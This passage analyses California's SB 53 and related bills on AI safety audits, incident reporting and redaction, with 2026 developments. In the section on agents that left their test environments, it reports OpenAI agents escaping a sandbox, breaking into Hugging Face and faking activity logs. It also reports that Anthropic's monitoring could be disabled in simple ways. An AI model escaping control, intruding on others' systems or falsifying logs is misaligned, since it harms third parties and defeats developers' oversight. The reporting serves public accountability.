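These doubts are more about when to require audits than whether to publish them. A poor auditor's published report might falsely reassure people, but outsiders can compare published reports and notice which auditors do careless work. With confidential summaries, only officials could do this, and they would have only a high-level account to work from.

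### Candour and public pressure

Perhaps the best argument for confidentiality, which the trade associations barely made, is that a company has less reason to let its lawyers soften a report that will stay in a regulator's files. Published documents can also be used against a company in court. Transformer pointed out, as an advantage of the bill, that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. That possibility also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

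Anthropic had raised a related problem in 2024, when it warned Newsom that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It suggested remedies such as stronger liability and private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes, but it did not suggest more secrecy.

Candour towards a regulator is useful only if the regulator does something with what it learns, and Cal OES cannot itself sue for penalties.

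The argument also applies less to audits than to incident reports. A company decides how much to admit in an incident report, but under both SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53, the auditor would have had a right to see the company's records. Employees might still speak less freely to an auditor whose findings will be published. The letters give no evidence of how much information would be lost this way, or of how much public pressure would improve companies' behaviour.

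## What has SB 53 revealed, and kept confidential, since January 2026?

SB 53 is still in force, and no federal law has displaced it. In September 2026, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Attempts to write one include a draft bill that, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), leaked from Anthropic and would have overridden much state law. In November, Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still treated basic questions about SB 53 as open, such as how detailed a company's framework has to be and how the state should sort the information it receives about incidents.

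The Act has produced little public information so far. The most important safety disclosures of 2026 came voluntarily from companies and from outside evaluators to whom companies chose to give access.

### Filings, frameworks and enforcement

Cal OES has set up an online portal for SB 53's confidential reports. It is for developers to file incident reports and summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, and members of the public can also submit reports, according to the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which links to the portal. The public cannot tell how many reports, if any, Cal OES has received, because the page gives no count and the first anonymised report on incidents is not due until 2027.

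Legislators seem to know little more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local. An absence of incident reports would be weak evidence of noncompliance, since a company with no reportable incidents has nothing to file. The internal-use summaries are a better test, because large developers that assess the risks of internal use should be sending them regularly. Cal OES could presumably announce which companies had filed without revealing what they wrote.

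The published frameworks are easier to check. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high". The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, which it did not believe this one could do.

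The Midas Project could make its case only because both the framework and the model's safety report were public. But comparing them could not settle what the framework meant, and OpenAI, which wrote the ambiguous passage, stood to benefit from the ambiguity. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required an auditor to point out any part of the protocol too vague to judge, but the enacted law leaves it to the Attorney General and the courts to decide what the framework meant.

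SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In its latest AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

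*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted much of this before the law took effect. It argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into a security incident at OpenAI. Mission Local does not specify which law he is investigating under and mentions no penalty against any developer. According to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Bonta also plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". They should help his office, because the Act gives it no auditor's report to start from.

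### Agents that left their test environments

The incident Bonta is investigating became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reported that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. According to Mission Local, the intrusion involved about 700 agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal without supervision.

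Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July, it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in all four cases, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic notified the affected organisations.

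SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report its cases to the state, and Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in either. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

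This is clearly right for most of the Act's definition. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that serious harm has already happened, and there are no reports of such harm. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

KQED reported that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading may be too broad. The Act excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local reported that some of the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like using deception against the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that agents looking for the answers to a test did not show a greater risk of mass casualties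 or billion-dollar damage. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk specifically covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The question looks closer than Cal OES suggested, though the office's answer is defensible.

Anthropic's cases are easier to classify. They fit none of the four definitions because they involved neither an injury nor deception of the developer. The models had wrong information about where they were, and human error had connected them to the internet. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the first three cases had not affected customer data, according to CalMatters' transcript.

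Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. That is plausible, because the bill's definition of a safety incident did not require an injury and included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If the bill had covered the incident, the state would have learned more through a report to the Attorney General, but the bill did not require anyone to publish that report.

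An audit might have made a bigger difference. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, investigate the break-in. The two groups published a report in late August. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had responded. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about what the company did. SB 1047 would have required an auditor to assess the company's internal controls.

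Anthropic's fourth case is a small piece of evidence that outside scrutiny helps uncover incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed some tests that had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic noticed the missed tests and found an incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

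Voluntary disclosure has spread since then. In July, according to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures of this kind. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also covered incidents involving Google and Meta. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents there have been.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

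METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing so far to a published audit of a frontier developer. Unlike the auditors in the two bills, METR judges whether Anthropic's claims about risk are sound, not whether the company obeyed a law. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to commission the reviews.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models and kept the full version private. The public version, *Risk Report* (2026), argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was unlikely, partly because monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch it. It acknowledged that the monitoring did not cover all of the company's use of agents and could be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the full version, to keep them out of search engines and future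 models' training data. This is a reasonable public-safety ground for redaction, because a model that had read about the weaknesses might learn to exploit them.

METR read the full version and published its conclusions in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put less weight on the safeguards and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

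Someone who read only the public version would probably have concluded that the monitoring had gaps but was good enough to reduce the risk. After reading METR's review, they would still think the risk was low, but would not expect it to stay low as the models improved. The redactions hid quite a lot about why the risk was low, but little about its overall level.

METR could publish its opinion of the examples but not the examples themselves, so readers have to trust its judgment. They also had to rely on Anthropic not to use its right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. METR worked only from the internal report, without wider access to the company's records.

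METR published two further reviews on 5 November under different terms. It now had extensive access to other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for this review, saying it had removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

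This reason is closer to a trade-secret claim than to the public-safety claim in August, although speeding up rivals could also create safety risks. It is also harder for outsiders to test, because they can see why a list of monitoring gaps might be dangerous but cannot judge whether an unseen research result would help a competitor.

Redaction did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. METR had been blunter about the company's February report, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its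 claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

Anthropic has proposed making such reviews compulsory. In June, it recommended a law under which independent evaluators would read developers' unredacted risk reports and publish reviews of them, including judgments on whether the redactions were appropriate, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). SB 53 requires developers to justify their own redactions, so having outsiders read and assess the redacted passages would be a substantial change.

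### Audits return to the Legislature

The incidents revived interest in the ideas Newsom had vetoed in 2024. In September he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that brought back parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 9 September, he also signed two bills on outside assessment, AB 1405 and SB 813, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

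AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, regulates AI auditors. The state must open a public registry of them by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's controls meet the requirements of state law. That should include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, have financial interests that would impair their independence, or seek a job with a company while auditing it. These rules address trade associations' complaint, still being made in 2026, that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession.

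The auditor must report the results to the company, including whether the company followed its own safety protocols and where the auditor lacked evidence or access. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The public registry will list the auditors and the standards they use, but not their findings.

A March 2026 version of the bill, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), barred auditors from disclosing a company's confidential information except in listed circumstances, such as an official inquiry. The final law omits this clause, so confidentiality will depend mainly on the contract between auditor and company and, for accountants, on their professional rules. A company could let its auditor publish a report, or keep a bad one confidential.

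SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates a voluntary system in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by McNerney's office. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed on 1 July required the state to publish the standards for assessments, but not the results. The office's account of the signed law does not mention a requirement to publish results either.

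The Assembly committee had held up the audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act as a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and does not require an audit, so there will be no audit report for New York's officials or the public to read.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by November Ziosi counted Illinois among the states with frameworks inspired by SB 53. The bill largely copies SB 53 but requires large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can see the auditor's report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings on its website. The public would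 learn less from this summary than from SB 1047's redacted report, but more than from the anonymous statistics in California's July 2025 draft. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.
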